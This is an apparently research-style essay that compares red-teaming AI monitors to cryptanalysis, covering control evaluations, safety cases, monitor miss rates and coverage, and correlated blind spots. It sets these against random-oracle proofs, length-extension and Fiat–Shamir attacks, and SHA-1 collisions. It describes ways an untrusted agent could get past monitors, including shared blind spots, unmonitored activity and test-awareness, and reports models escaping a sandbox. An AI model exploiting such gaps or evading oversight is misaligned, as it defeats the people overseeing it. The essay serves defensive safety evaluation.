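# Red-teaming AI monitors as cryptanalysis: estimating the risk that idealized safety arguments leave out

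## Background: AI monitors, red teams and concrete ciphers

An AI monitor is a model or program that reads an AI agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful. AI companies run monitors on the agents they use internally, since an agent with access to code, servers and training runs can do damage long before anyone outside the company has used it. A red team tests a monitor by producing harmful actions on purpose and counting how many go unflagged. If the monitor flags them all, that is some evidence that it works, but it is hard to say how much, because the red team may have been weak.

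Cryptographers have faced this difficulty for decades. They prove theorems about systems with perfect components, but ship products with real ciphers and hash functions. They judge the risk this substitution introduces mostly by how hard skilled people have tried and failed to break the real components. This is the residual risk, which remains even if we accept everything the safety argument proves. Monitors carry a residual risk too, and the cryptographers' way of estimating theirs is a natural place to look for help.

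### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a company lets a capable coding agent edit code, start experiments and read logs on its internal systems, mostly without a person watching. The company trained the agent to be helpful but cannot rule out that it has other aims, so an evaluator treats it as an *untrusted model*, meaning a capable model assumed to be one that may work against its developer. A weaker model monitors what the agent does and flags some of it for human review. The evaluator treats this monitor as a *trusted model*, meaning one assumed not to help the agent deliberately. The monitor is trusted partly because a less capable model is less able to plan a deception, but its weakness is also a concern because it has to judge work it could not have done itself. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares what the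 three laboratories have disclosed, reports that Anthropic has roughly this arrangement, with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the usual division of labour, in which a monitor flags activity and people then examine it, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response. "Offline" means that all this happens after the agent has acted. It makes sense to distinguish the *monitor* from the *overseer*, which is the monitor together with the people and procedures that act on its flags, because the two can perform quite differently. As GovAI points out, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged.

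Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the company's reviewers can read 100 flags a day. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, then has to stay at about 1% or below. Setting the monitor to flag more actions could lower its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions shown to it that it fails to flag, but the reviewers would then get more flags than they could read. A miss rate therefore means very little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 actions take place in a part of the company's systems that the monitor does not read. Its *coverage*, the share of the agent's activity that it sees, is then 95%, and the miss rate leaves out any harmful actions in the other 5%.

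### What a control evaluation measures

A *control evaluation* is a test in which a red team plays the untrusted model and tries to cause harm despite the overseer. A defending team first sets up the overseer by choosing the monitor, the threshold for a flag and the rules for review. The red team then usually directs a capable model to do ordinary work and slip in something harmful. The rule or procedure the red team uses to generate these attempts is its *attack policy*. Evaluators count how many harmful attempts succeed and how many harmless runs the monitor flags.

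OpenAI and Anthropic both do a version of this with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. GovAI would like companies to publish more figures: the fraction of model outputs that monitors read, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. The figures about synthetic attacks are only useful if those attacks resemble real ones. A miss rate measured on clumsy sabotage may not hold for more skillful sabotage.

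Some evaluators try to find out whether an agent is hostile instead of assuming that it is. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations and red teaming found no propensity to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice if it did. The claim about evaluations depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, and a hostile model would have good reason to behave well in a test that it recognised.

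A control evaluator goes around the problem. Write the risk over some period as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attempt})$$

where an attempt means that the agent tries at least once. Measuring intent means estimating the first factor. The control evaluator sets that factor to 1 and works on the second, so the answer is an upper bound on the risk from deliberate sabotage, provided that the estimate of the second factor is right. The bound may be far too pessimistic if the agent is in fact well disposed. That is a real cost, since the company pays for it in reviewers' hours and in useful work it forbids, but the error is at least on the safe side.

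Some of the problem of test-awareness remains, though. A model that recognises the evaluation could attack less skilfully than it can when the red team tells it to attack, which would make the monitor look better than it is. The red team therefore has to show that it elicited the model's full ability. This still depends on how the model behaves under test, but it is a narrower question than whether the model is aligned.

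### Four kinds of safety argument

The result of a control evaluation usually feeds into a *safety case*, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out what one for advanced AI might contain. In their version the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below some threshold, for which they give 0.1% as an example. They sort the available arguments into four kinds:

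- *Inability*: the AI systems could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching.
- *Control*: they could not cause it given the measures in place around them.
- *Trustworthiness*: they could cause it but will not, because they robustly behave as intended.
- *Deference*: AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the systems are safe.

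Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An inability argument no longer works for the coding agent, because an agent that can rewrite a company's training code can also spoil it. Apollo Research's four claims mostly belong under trustworthiness. The case for letting the agent work under a monitor is a control argument.

In a control argument, the developer first shows that the control measures restrict what the AI systems can do, and then that the systems cannot evade those measures and cause harm. For the second part, Clymer and colleagues reuse the structure of an inability argument. The developer assumes that some of the models pursue the best harmful strategy available to them, and a red team tries to list these strategies and show that none works. The argument also needs the premise that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the AI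 systems at finding strategies.

Clymer and colleagues concede that this premise could be difficult to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of everything. Nearly all of the difficulty in the coding agent's case lies in this premise. If the red team did find the agent's best strategy and the overseer stopped it, the conclusion follows with little trouble. But the evaluation's results don't show that the red team found it, because they would look the same whether the overseer can stop every strategy or the red team overlooked the good ones.

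### Perfect components and real ones

Cryptographers build large systems out of *primitives*, basic components such as ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A signature scheme lets one party mark a message so that anyone can check where it came from and nobody can forge the mark. A software company might combine a hash function and a signature scheme by signing the fingerprint of each update it sends out. Customers' machines then refuse any update without a valid signature.

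A *security proof* for such a system generally shows that any method for forging an update could be turned into a method for breaking one of the primitives. The proof therefore rules out forgery only if the primitives are secure. This lets attackers and defenders concentrate on a few small parts instead of the whole system.

For some systems, cryptographers cannot find a proof of that sort, so they make a stronger assumption. They prove the theorem in an *idealized model*, which replaces the primitive with a perfect version. The best-known example is the random oracle model, in which the hash function gives every new file a truly random fingerprint. Nobody can use such a function in practice, because it would need a table with an entry for every possible file. Engineers therefore replace the ideal function with a concrete hash function, a step called *instantiation*. The concrete function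 is a short program that anyone can read, with a fixed sequence of operations.

Two kinds of attack are now possible, and only one should worry the engineers. A *generic attack* doesn't depend on the component's inner structure, so it would work on the perfect version too. Suppose an attacker wants a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, so that a signature on the first is also valid for the second. With 256-bit fingerprints, any given pair of files matches with probability $2^{-256}$. But $q$ files contain about $q^2/2$ pairs, so a match becomes likely once $q$ gets near $2^{128}$. That is far smaller than $2^{256}$ but still infeasible, since a machine that computed a billion billion fingerprints a second would need around ten trillion years. The designers chose 256 bits because of this attack.

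*Cryptanalysis* is the search for attacks on a concrete primitive that exploit its structure. The primitive's fixed sequence of operations may contain a regularity that lets an attacker find a match in far fewer than $2^{128}$ steps. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the perfect version, which has no structure to exploit. No theorem rules out such a shortcut for the hash functions in everyday use either, so the evidence cryptographers have is the record of people's attempts to find one.

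The ways the coding agent's monitor can fail divide similarly. Harm outside the monitor's coverage would get past even a perfect monitor, so it resembles a generic attack, and a careful safety case can account for it in advance. If the monitor reads a harmful action and passes it as harmless because of something peculiar to that model, the failure corresponds to a cryptanalytic break, which can't be found by reasoning about ideal monitors.

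Cryptographers and evaluators of monitors therefore both need to estimate how likely the concrete component is to fail, even when everyone accepts the proof, and how much a failed attack should change that estimate. A failed attack is evidence of strength only to the extent that the same attacker would probably have succeeded against something weak. Cryptographers have a saying, usually credited to Bruce Schneier, that anyone can design a cipher that he himself cannot break. GovAI makes much the same criticism of OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, a perfect score against them is little evidence that the monitor is good. It is harder to decide how much a good attacker's failure should count.

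### Monitors as the main oversight

This is now a practical question. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. AI companies also now use AI to write more internal code than they can have people read. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* discusses the incident alongside two figures on this internal use. Anthropic said that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI said that the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

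By November 2026, AI monitors, "often built from the developers' own internal models", were the main oversight of internally deployed agents, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and that the system alerts human responders when it finds something that may need intervention. In one September incident, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

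The monitor did its job here, which is encouraging, but this is a single success. A monitor raises no alert for the incidents it misses, so its miss rate cannot be calculated from its catches alone, however many there are. Measuring that rate requires a known number of harmful actions, which is why companies need red teams to supply them even when their monitors visibly catch things.

The monitors in this description also differ from the one in the running case. A company that builds its monitor from the same model as its agent cannot argue that the monitor is trustworthy because it is weak, so it needs another reason to trust it. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore separate the claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent from the claims that monitors cover every internal deployment and that they deserve trust. They want independent evaluators inside the company to test such claims. The people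 and procedures also need testing because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states, many risks depend on the controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself.

### Earlier comparisons with computer security

For years, writers on the "security mindset" have urged AI researchers to learn from computer security. They advise researchers to imagine an intelligent, persistent adversary and to presume every design broken, including their own, until it has survived a sustained attack by someone else. They openly took this attitude from cryptography. The advice is useful before and during an attack, but it doesn't cover how to put a number on the remaining risk when a design survives.

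In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw six lessons from cybersecurity for safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. They liken the hunt for jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat such training, to the hunt for zero-day exploits, attacks the defender has never seen. They argue that a defender cannot stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources to develop than new defences. They also compare a rogue model with malicious software that checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and, if so, does nothing suspicious. This comparison supports the decision in control evaluations to assume hostile intent rather than measure it.

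But they discuss training the model, not monitoring it with a second model, and they conclude that developers should leave the arms race and build systems on more principled foundations. They may well be right, but a company that already has an agent at work and a monitor reading its actions must still decide whether to let the agent continue next month, so it needs an estimate of how good the current monitor is.

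None of these works treats a red-teamed monitor as cryptographers treat a cipher at every step, from the proof to the record of failed attacks to an estimate of the remaining risk. The full comparison is therefore a proposal with no established practice behind it. Each step needs its own check, starting with the proof, because a control argument contains much less proof than a cryptography paper.

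## Separate what is proved from what is assumed

The control argument for the coding agent consists mostly of measurements, followed by a short deduction. Even in cryptography, where a proof can run to pages, anyone assessing whether a real product is secure has to work out which part of the claim the proof covers. The random oracle model is a good example to learn from, because cryptographers have argued about it for thirty years and know fairly precisely how relying on it can lead to wrong conclusions.

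### Counting an attacker's queries

Ribeiro's lecture notes, *The Random Oracle Model*, describe the ideal hash function as a procedure, which a clerk with an initially empty table could carry out. If an input is not in the table, the clerk tosses a coin for each bit of the output, records the result and returns it. If the input is already there, the clerk returns the recorded output. Users and attackers all consult the same clerk and can submit any input, but only the clerk sees the table.

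The attacker may use any strategy and unlimited computing power. Neither helps between queries, because each output is chosen at random only when someone first asks for it. A proof in this model therefore only has to count queries.

Take a *message authentication code*, a short tag that shows that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. Two parties share a random key $k$ of $n$ bits, and the tag for a message $m$ is $H(k \| m)$, the hash of the key followed by the message. The attacker may ask for tags on any messages and wins by producing a valid tag for some new message $m^\star$. Ribeiro's proof that this is secure takes three steps:

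1. A query that doesn't consist of a possible key followed by $m^\star$ concerns a different row of the table, so its answer reveals nothing about the tag the attacker needs.
2. Each of the other queries is a guess at the key. If all the guesses are wrong, the attacker knows nothing about the right tag, and a tag of $\ell$ bits offered blindly is correct with probability $2^{-\ell}$.
3. The chance that one of $q$ guesses hits the key is at most $q/2^n$.

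The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{q}{2^n} + \frac{1}{2^{\ell}}$$

Suppose the key has 128 bits and the tag 256, and the attacker owns the machine imagined earlier, which computes a billion billion hashes a second. In two weeks it makes about $2^{80}$ queries, so the bound is $2^{80}/2^{128} = 2^{-48}$, or about 1 in 280 trillion. With an 80-bit key, the same machine would try every key in those two weeks.

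We can bound the chance of a *collision*, two inputs with the same output, by counting pairs, as with the harmless and harmful files earlier. With $q$ queries, the chance is at most about $q^2/2^{\ell+1}$. For a 128-bit output and $2^{64}$ queries, which take the machine 18 seconds, the bound is one half (the actual chance is about 39%). For a 256-bit output, two weeks of queries give a chance of at most $2^{-97}$. This is why designers make hash outputs about twice as long as the keys they use with them.

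Both bounds hold for every attacker who learns about $H$ only by asking for its values. The proof is usually described as assuming that the hash function is random, which is false for every hash function anyone can use. Douglas Stinson, in a note also called *The Random Oracle Model*, prefers to treat the limit on the attacker as the assumption. The proof then rules out generic attacks, which he calls "hash-generic", whether or not the function is random.

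He compares this with Victor Shoup's theorem on the discrete logarithm problem, in which an attacker must recover a secret exponent from the result of a calculation in a mathematical group. Shoup proved that a generic attack, which treats the group as a black box, needs about as many steps as the square root of the group's size. For the integers modulo a prime, mathematicians have a much faster method called index calculus, which uses the fact that the group's elements are ordinary numbers. For well-chosen elliptic curves, they know of nothing better than the generic attacks. Shoup's theorem applies equally to both groups, so the evidence that they differ in security comes only from the search for non-generic attacks.

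### A tag that passes the proof and fails in use

The message authentication code above shows how easily an instantiation can go wrong. To use it, engineers need a real hash function, and many of these, including SHA-256, follow the *Merkle–Damgård* method. This method splits the input into blocks and processes them in order. At each step, a *compression function* takes the current state and the next block and returns a new state. The state after the last block is the hash.

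Suppose an attacker sees a message $m$ and its tag $H(k \| m)$. The tag is exactly the state the computation had reached after reading the key and the message, so the attacker can load it and feed in another block $y$. The result is a valid tag for a longer message that begins with $m$ and ends with $y$. The attacker needs the key's length to get the padding right, but not the key itself. Cryptographers call this *length extension*. The proof bounded the attacker's chance of success at 1 in 280 trillion after two weeks of computing, but this attack succeeds every time, with one observed tag and almost no computation.

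The proof is correct, but its first step assumes that different rows of the table are unrelated, so that knowing the tag for $m$ doesn't help anyone find the tag for a longer message. That assumption fails for a Merkle–Damgård function, where a short public computation on the tag for $m$ gives the tags for some longer messages.

The hash function doesn't have to be weak in the usual sense for this to happen. Finding a collision in it may be entirely infeasible, and even a perfectly random compression function wouldn't help, because the trouble lies in how the method chains the blocks together. Ribeiro's notes raise the idea that any collision-resistant function would do here and call it terrible. Years of failed attempts to find collisions are good evidence about signatures on files, but they say almost nothing about this use of the same function. (The standard repair, HMAC, hashes the result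 a second time with the key, so that outsiders never see a state they can continue from.)

### The dispute over what such proofs are worth

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who introduced the random oracle model in 1993, proposed that a proof in the model is evidence of security when a good hash function replaces the oracle. Most cryptographers still hold a similar view. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, calls such proofs strong evidence but not a guarantee.

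In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every concrete hash function. Ueli Maurer, Renato Renner and Clemens Holenstein later found a simpler version, which adds a contrived rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer tries to run it as a program, and if the program reproduces the hash function on enough test inputs, the signer reveals the secret key.

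The rule is harmless with a random oracle. Suppose the message is a 100,000-bit program, and the signer tests it on 1,000 inputs with 256-bit outputs. There are at most $2^{100{,}000}$ programs of that length, and each matches all 256,000 random output bits with probability $2^{-256{,}000}$, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $2^{-156{,}000}$. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's published code, which fits easily into 100,000 bits, and receives the key.

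Nobody would build this scheme, and Stinson makes the same point about the original one. But it rules out any theorem that every scheme secure with a random oracle stays secure with a good enough hash function. It doesn't show how often ordinary schemes fail. The three authors drew such different lessons from their result that they ended the paper with three separate conclusions. Halevi still preferred standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to standards built on schemes with no proof.

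Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes gave probably the best-known defence of the random oracle model in their 2015 twenty-year retrospective. They found no evidence that needing a random oracle for its proof makes a protocol weaker in practice. They also described cases in which designers made a special effort to avoid random oracles and produced protocols with weaknesses that the originals lacked.

This argument from a track record deserves some weight, since people had tried to break these protocols for two decades. But the record applies only to particular protocols and hash functions. Stinson wrote that nobody had broken a practical protocol of this kind when it used a good hash function, and gave SHA-1 as an example, but SHA-1 is no longer a good hash function. The record is also weaker evidence about new uses of old proofs, and researchers found a problem with one such use in 2025.

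### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that some claim is true, for instance that a long computation gave the stated result. The verifier catches cheating by sending random challenges that the prover could not have prepared for. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each challenge with the hash of everything sent so far. The prover can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. For example, a voter can prove that an encrypted ballot is well-formed even when no verifier is online.

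Deriving the challenge by hashing the prover's messages is sound if the hash is a random oracle, because the prover cannot know the challenge before fixing those messages. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), nevertheless got a practical proof system of this kind to accept false claims. The system uses the GKR protocol, a popular way to check large computations named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

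For example, in a toy protocol from *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025), the prover picks a program and claims to know a secret input that makes the program output a value $y$.

1. The prover commits to the program and the secret input by sending short fingerprints of them.
2. The verifier sends a random number $\rho$.
3. The prover reveals the program and the input. The verifier checks them against the fingerprints, runs the program and accepts if the output is either $y$ or $\rho$ (with a zero in front, so that nobody confuses the two).

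Accepting $\rho$ is harmless while a live verifier picks the number, because the prover has to choose a program and an input first, and the chance that they produce a random 128-bit number is $2^{-128}$. After the Fiat–Shamir step, $\rho$ is the hash of things the prover has already written, so the prover can choose a program that computes that hash. The program then outputs $\rho$ every time, and the verifier accepts a false claim. Khovratovich and colleagues achieved a comparable effect in a protocol with no deliberate loophole.

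Arnon and Yogev explain why the proof with a random oracle didn't cover this. In such a proof, the theorist fixes the interactive protocol before introducing the oracle, so the program that the prover chooses can't access the oracle. A real hash function is a small piece of code that the prover can copy into the program. The gap resembles the one behind length extension. In both cases, the proof relied on two things being unrelated, which was true only in the ideal setting.

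Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the paper exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical breaks, since it still works only in highly contrived situations. Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), calls the ideal models "bogus" and warns that they sometimes inspire confidence in schemes that are totally insecure. Arnon and Yogev call the attack particularly alarming because it threatens proof systems that already secure blockchain networks.

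The programs are contrived, as Schneier says, but an attacker who gets to choose the program can contrive one. A company that uses such a proof system should therefore find out whether outsiders can choose the program. That depends on the company's own deployment, so it can't be determined from a general theorem.

Several groups have since tried to repair or test the method. Arnon and Yogev's repair makes the prover solve a puzzle before obtaining each challenge. Solving the puzzle takes longer than the program being proved can run, so the program can no longer compute its own challenge. The verifier only has to check the prover's solution. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure in a more demanding ideal model, in which the program can query the oracle too. The ordinary Fiat–Shamir method fails in that model, so the new proof rules out a family of attacks that the old one did not. They admit that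 an attacker might still exploit a property of a real hash function that their model leaves out, and their formal analysis covers only three-message protocols.

*Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) does without the random oracle for certain proofs with many rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) notes that cryptanalysts usually study the weaknesses of the Fiat-Shamir method separately from those of a concrete hash function, and it presents candidate attacks that combine the two.

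Meanwhile people go on using Fiat–Shamir. Orrù (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, has drafted a general specification for it. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, reviewed a GKR-based system called Longfellow and concluded that it takes adequate measures against the recent attacks. (Three of the four reviewers work for Ligero Inc., and Longfellow is partly built on the Ligero proof system, so "independent" needs a little caution.)

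*VRMaaS* (2026) applies the method to AI, using it to produce verifiable proofs about the output of a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. The prototype derives its challenges from a hash function called Poseidon2. If Poseidon2 behaves as a random oracle, a cheat who makes $Q$ queries gains an advantage of at most $Q/2^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the length of the hash output. This is the key-guessing bound again, and it depends on the random-oracle assumption, which Hovhannisyan and colleagues are testing for closely related functions.

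A good response is to label each part of an argument by how well supported it is. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, does this for a system that checks updates to a database, recording for every result whether a computer has checked the proof or it exists only on paper. Kim names the paper's single cryptographic assumption and identifies the one result that depends on it. The probability bounds all apply to the interactive protocol, not the Fiat–Shamir version. Kim also discloses that AI systems drafted the paper proofs, which makes it more useful to know which steps a proof checker has confirmed.

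### Prefer designs that suffer least

Even a clearly labelled assumption may be false, and the damage that follows varies greatly between designs. *How Risky Is the Random-Oracle Model?* (Leurent and Nguyen, 2009) compares how a flaw in the hash function would affect several signature schemes that all have random oracle proofs. In one scheme, a single collision can reveal the secret key. A slight change prevents this and leaves the proof intact. Leurent and Nguyen therefore advise designers choosing between schemes with similar proofs to take the one that is damaged least when the hash function is defective.

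The advice applies directly to monitors. Suppose two companies use the same monitor, with the same miss rate, to watch their coding agents. One company lets its agent's changes take effect at once, and the other holds them for a day. A miss at the first company may be irreversible, while someone at the second has a day to notice the problem by other means. Even if both safety cases contained the same evidence about the monitor, the second company would have less residual risk.

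### Human judgement as an oracle

The closest equivalent to a random oracle proof in AI oversight is probably a theorem about debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a much weaker judge decides between them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, and only human judgement can decide whether a passage is right, but it would be too expensive to have experts read every contract the model writes during training.

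They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to short questions. The whole task is then a long computation that consults the oracle at some steps. One debater presents the computation, and the other tries to show where it went wrong. As a simplified example, if the debaters halve the disputed stretch in each round, a dispute over a million steps shrinks to one step after 20 rounds, and the human only has to judge that step.

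In the basic version of the theorem, the computation takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ memory. The honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, the verifier needs about $S \log T$, and the number of questions to the human stays constant as the task grows. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The second debater is essential because the theorems that let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover are false once the computation can consult a black box.

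That is a strong result, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a computer check the proof of their main theorem for judges whose answers are partly random. The check gives confidence that the theorem follows from its assumptions. But the oracle is an idealized judge that differs from real ones in at least three ways.

The most basic difference is that the oracle defines what is correct. If careful human reviewers would approve a contract with a subtle trap in it, then approving it is correct by the theorem's definition. A random oracle doesn't have this problem, because whether a tag is forged doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

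Real judges also make correlated errors. In the version with randomness, the oracle's answers are independent random events, so the designers can get good verdicts from a mediocre judge by running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict. If each run is right two times in three, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. But if a judge misreads a certain kind of clause because of its wording, running the debate another hundred times will mostly produce the same mistake.

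The last difference is that humans answer questions only during training. After that, the models still debate, but people trust the first model's output unless the second model objects. The second model is then in effect a monitor, and whether it objects when it should depends on how well the training worked, which the theorem doesn't address.

The theorem also requires that the models can lay out the task in steps a human could check. Even then, the honest debater may struggle against what researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater falsely claims that an enormous number is prime, and splits this into many smaller claims of the form "the number has no factor in this range". One of these is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to identify it, which may be beyond both debaters.

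*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, lets the opponent attach a probability to each smaller claim, so the opponent no longer has to find the false one. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, under an added assumption of stability, roughly that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny errors in those probabilities. This removes one unrealistic demand on the honest debater, but somebody has to check the stability assumption for each kind of task.

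Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to two other assumptions, that the debaters are equally able and that one of them tells the truth. They show that a single untrusted model can be enough when the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. If at least 5% of the answers are false, 60 random checks find a false one about 95% of the time. An earlier theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that a single model can't be enough for computations in general. If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

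The coding agent's work looks more like that last case. One harmful action among 10,000 may be enough to do the damage, and reviewers who read 100 actions at random would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Random checks would therefore help the company little. It needs a way to pick out suspicious actions, so it still depends on how well the monitor performs in practice.

### Three checks that may be worth one

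Independence also matters in a place where nobody would think of writing a theorem. Suppose the company gives the coding agent's work three checks: a monitor that reads its actions, another that reads its reasoning, and an automated review of the code it submits. The red team finds that each check catches 90% of its attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

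$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, it is 10%. The red team's three figures are identical in the two cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 100.

The truth is likely to lie in between, and it doesn't take much overlap to spoil the calculation. Suppose that 1% of the red team's attacks are of a kind that none of the checks can recognise, and that errors on the rest are independent. To end up with a 10% miss rate overall, each check must miss about 9.1% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

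$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^3 \approx 0.011$$

which is about eleven times the figure for full independence. A shared blind spot that covers one attack in a hundred accounts for nearly all of it.

Monitors are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because developers often build them from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn observed, and monitors built from one model tend to have the same weaknesses. Human review can be even less independent, because a reviewer who reads only what a monitor flags cannot catch anything the monitor missed. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the two together stop 81%, rather than the 99% implied by multiplying their miss rates.

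The company can measure the overlap by running all three checks on the same attacks and counting those that every check misses. Out of 1,000 attacks, it should expect about 1 such miss if the errors are independent, 11 with the small blind spot and 100 if the checks always fail together. Testing each check on a different set of attacks cannot distinguish these cases, however large the sets are.

Even the joint count applies only to the red team's own mix of attacks. An agent that knew about the blind spot could use only attacks that exploit it, and nearly all of them would get through. So the 10% figure isn't an upper bound on the risk either, unless the red team's attack policy is about as good at finding such weaknesses as the agent would be.

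A safety case for the agent would be easier to judge if it listed its assumptions as Kim does. The table below lists the assumptions in the cryptographic examples and the running case, with a test for each.

| Assumption | Real component | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash outputs for related inputs are unrelated | A published function such as SHA-256 or Poseidon2 | Cryptanalysis of that function in the way the product uses it |
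| The program under proof cannot compute its own challenge | A program that the prover may be free to choose | Attempts to prove false claims with programs that contain the hash function |
| The judge's errors are independent | Human reviewers with similar training and habits | Several reviewers judge the same cases with known answers, and evaluators compare their mistakes |
| The opposing model objects when it should | A second AI model | Evaluators plant flaws and count how many the model points out |
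| The three checks miss different attacks | Monitors and reviews that may share a model | All the checks run on the same attacks, and evaluators count the joint misses |
| The red team finds the agent's best strategy | A particular team with limited time and tools | The team attacks an overseer with a weakness that the evaluators already know about |

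## Fix the claim and the attacker before testing

A red team can only refute a precise claim. If a company claims only that its monitor is reliable, it can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic or outside what it meant. Cryptographers avoid such disputes by agreeing on the claim before anyone attacks. For a cipher or hash function, they state the attacker's goal and access, and how much work the attack should take.

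### Claims in bits

Cryptographers measure the work of an attack in bits. A claim of $n$ bits means that the fastest attack takes about $2^n$ steps, where a step is usually one run of the cipher or hash function.

The kind of access can matter as much as the number of steps. An attacker with *known inputs* has some messages and their encrypted versions, while an attacker with *chosen inputs* also gets to pick the messages. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) has a 56-bit key, so anyone can break it by trying $2^{56}$ keys. In the early 1990s, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack that needs about $2^{47}$ chosen inputs, and Mitsuru Matsui published one that needs about $2^{43}$ known inputs. Both numbers are far below $2^{56}$, but $2^{47}$ inputs of eight bytes come to about a million gigabytes, and the attacker has to get the victim to encrypt all of it under one key. When the Electronic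 Frontier Foundation built a machine to break DES in 1998, it just tried keys and found the right one in under three days.

The attacker's goal also changes how many steps an attack should take. For a hash function with 160-bit outputs, finding a collision (two inputs with the same output) should take about $2^{80}$ steps, while finding an input that matches one particular output should take about $2^{160}$. A faster way to find collisions refutes the first claim but may not affect the second.

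### SHA-1 on paper and in practice

The hash function SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so people expected it to have 80 bits of security against collisions, meaning that finding one would take about $2^{80}$ steps. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that they estimated would take fewer than $2^{69}$ steps. If their analysis was right, the 80-bit claim was already false and overstated the work by a factor of about 2,000. But nobody had produced a collision, and $2^{69}$ steps was still an enormous computation.

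Pierre Karpman, Marc Stevens and Thomas Peyrin found collisions in 2015 and 2016 for SHA-1's compression function alone. Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, reports that the attack takes about $2^{57.5}$ steps, or less than two weeks on 64 graphics processors. These collisions didn't refute the claim about SHA-1 itself, because the attackers could choose the computation's starting state, which the SHA-1 standard fixes.

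*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented an actual collision, two PDF documents with different contents but the same hash. The computation was equivalent to about $2^{63.1}$ runs of the compression function and took roughly 6,500 years of CPU time and 100 years of GPU time. That is about 60 times less computation than the 2005 estimate and more than 100,000 times less than the generic attack.

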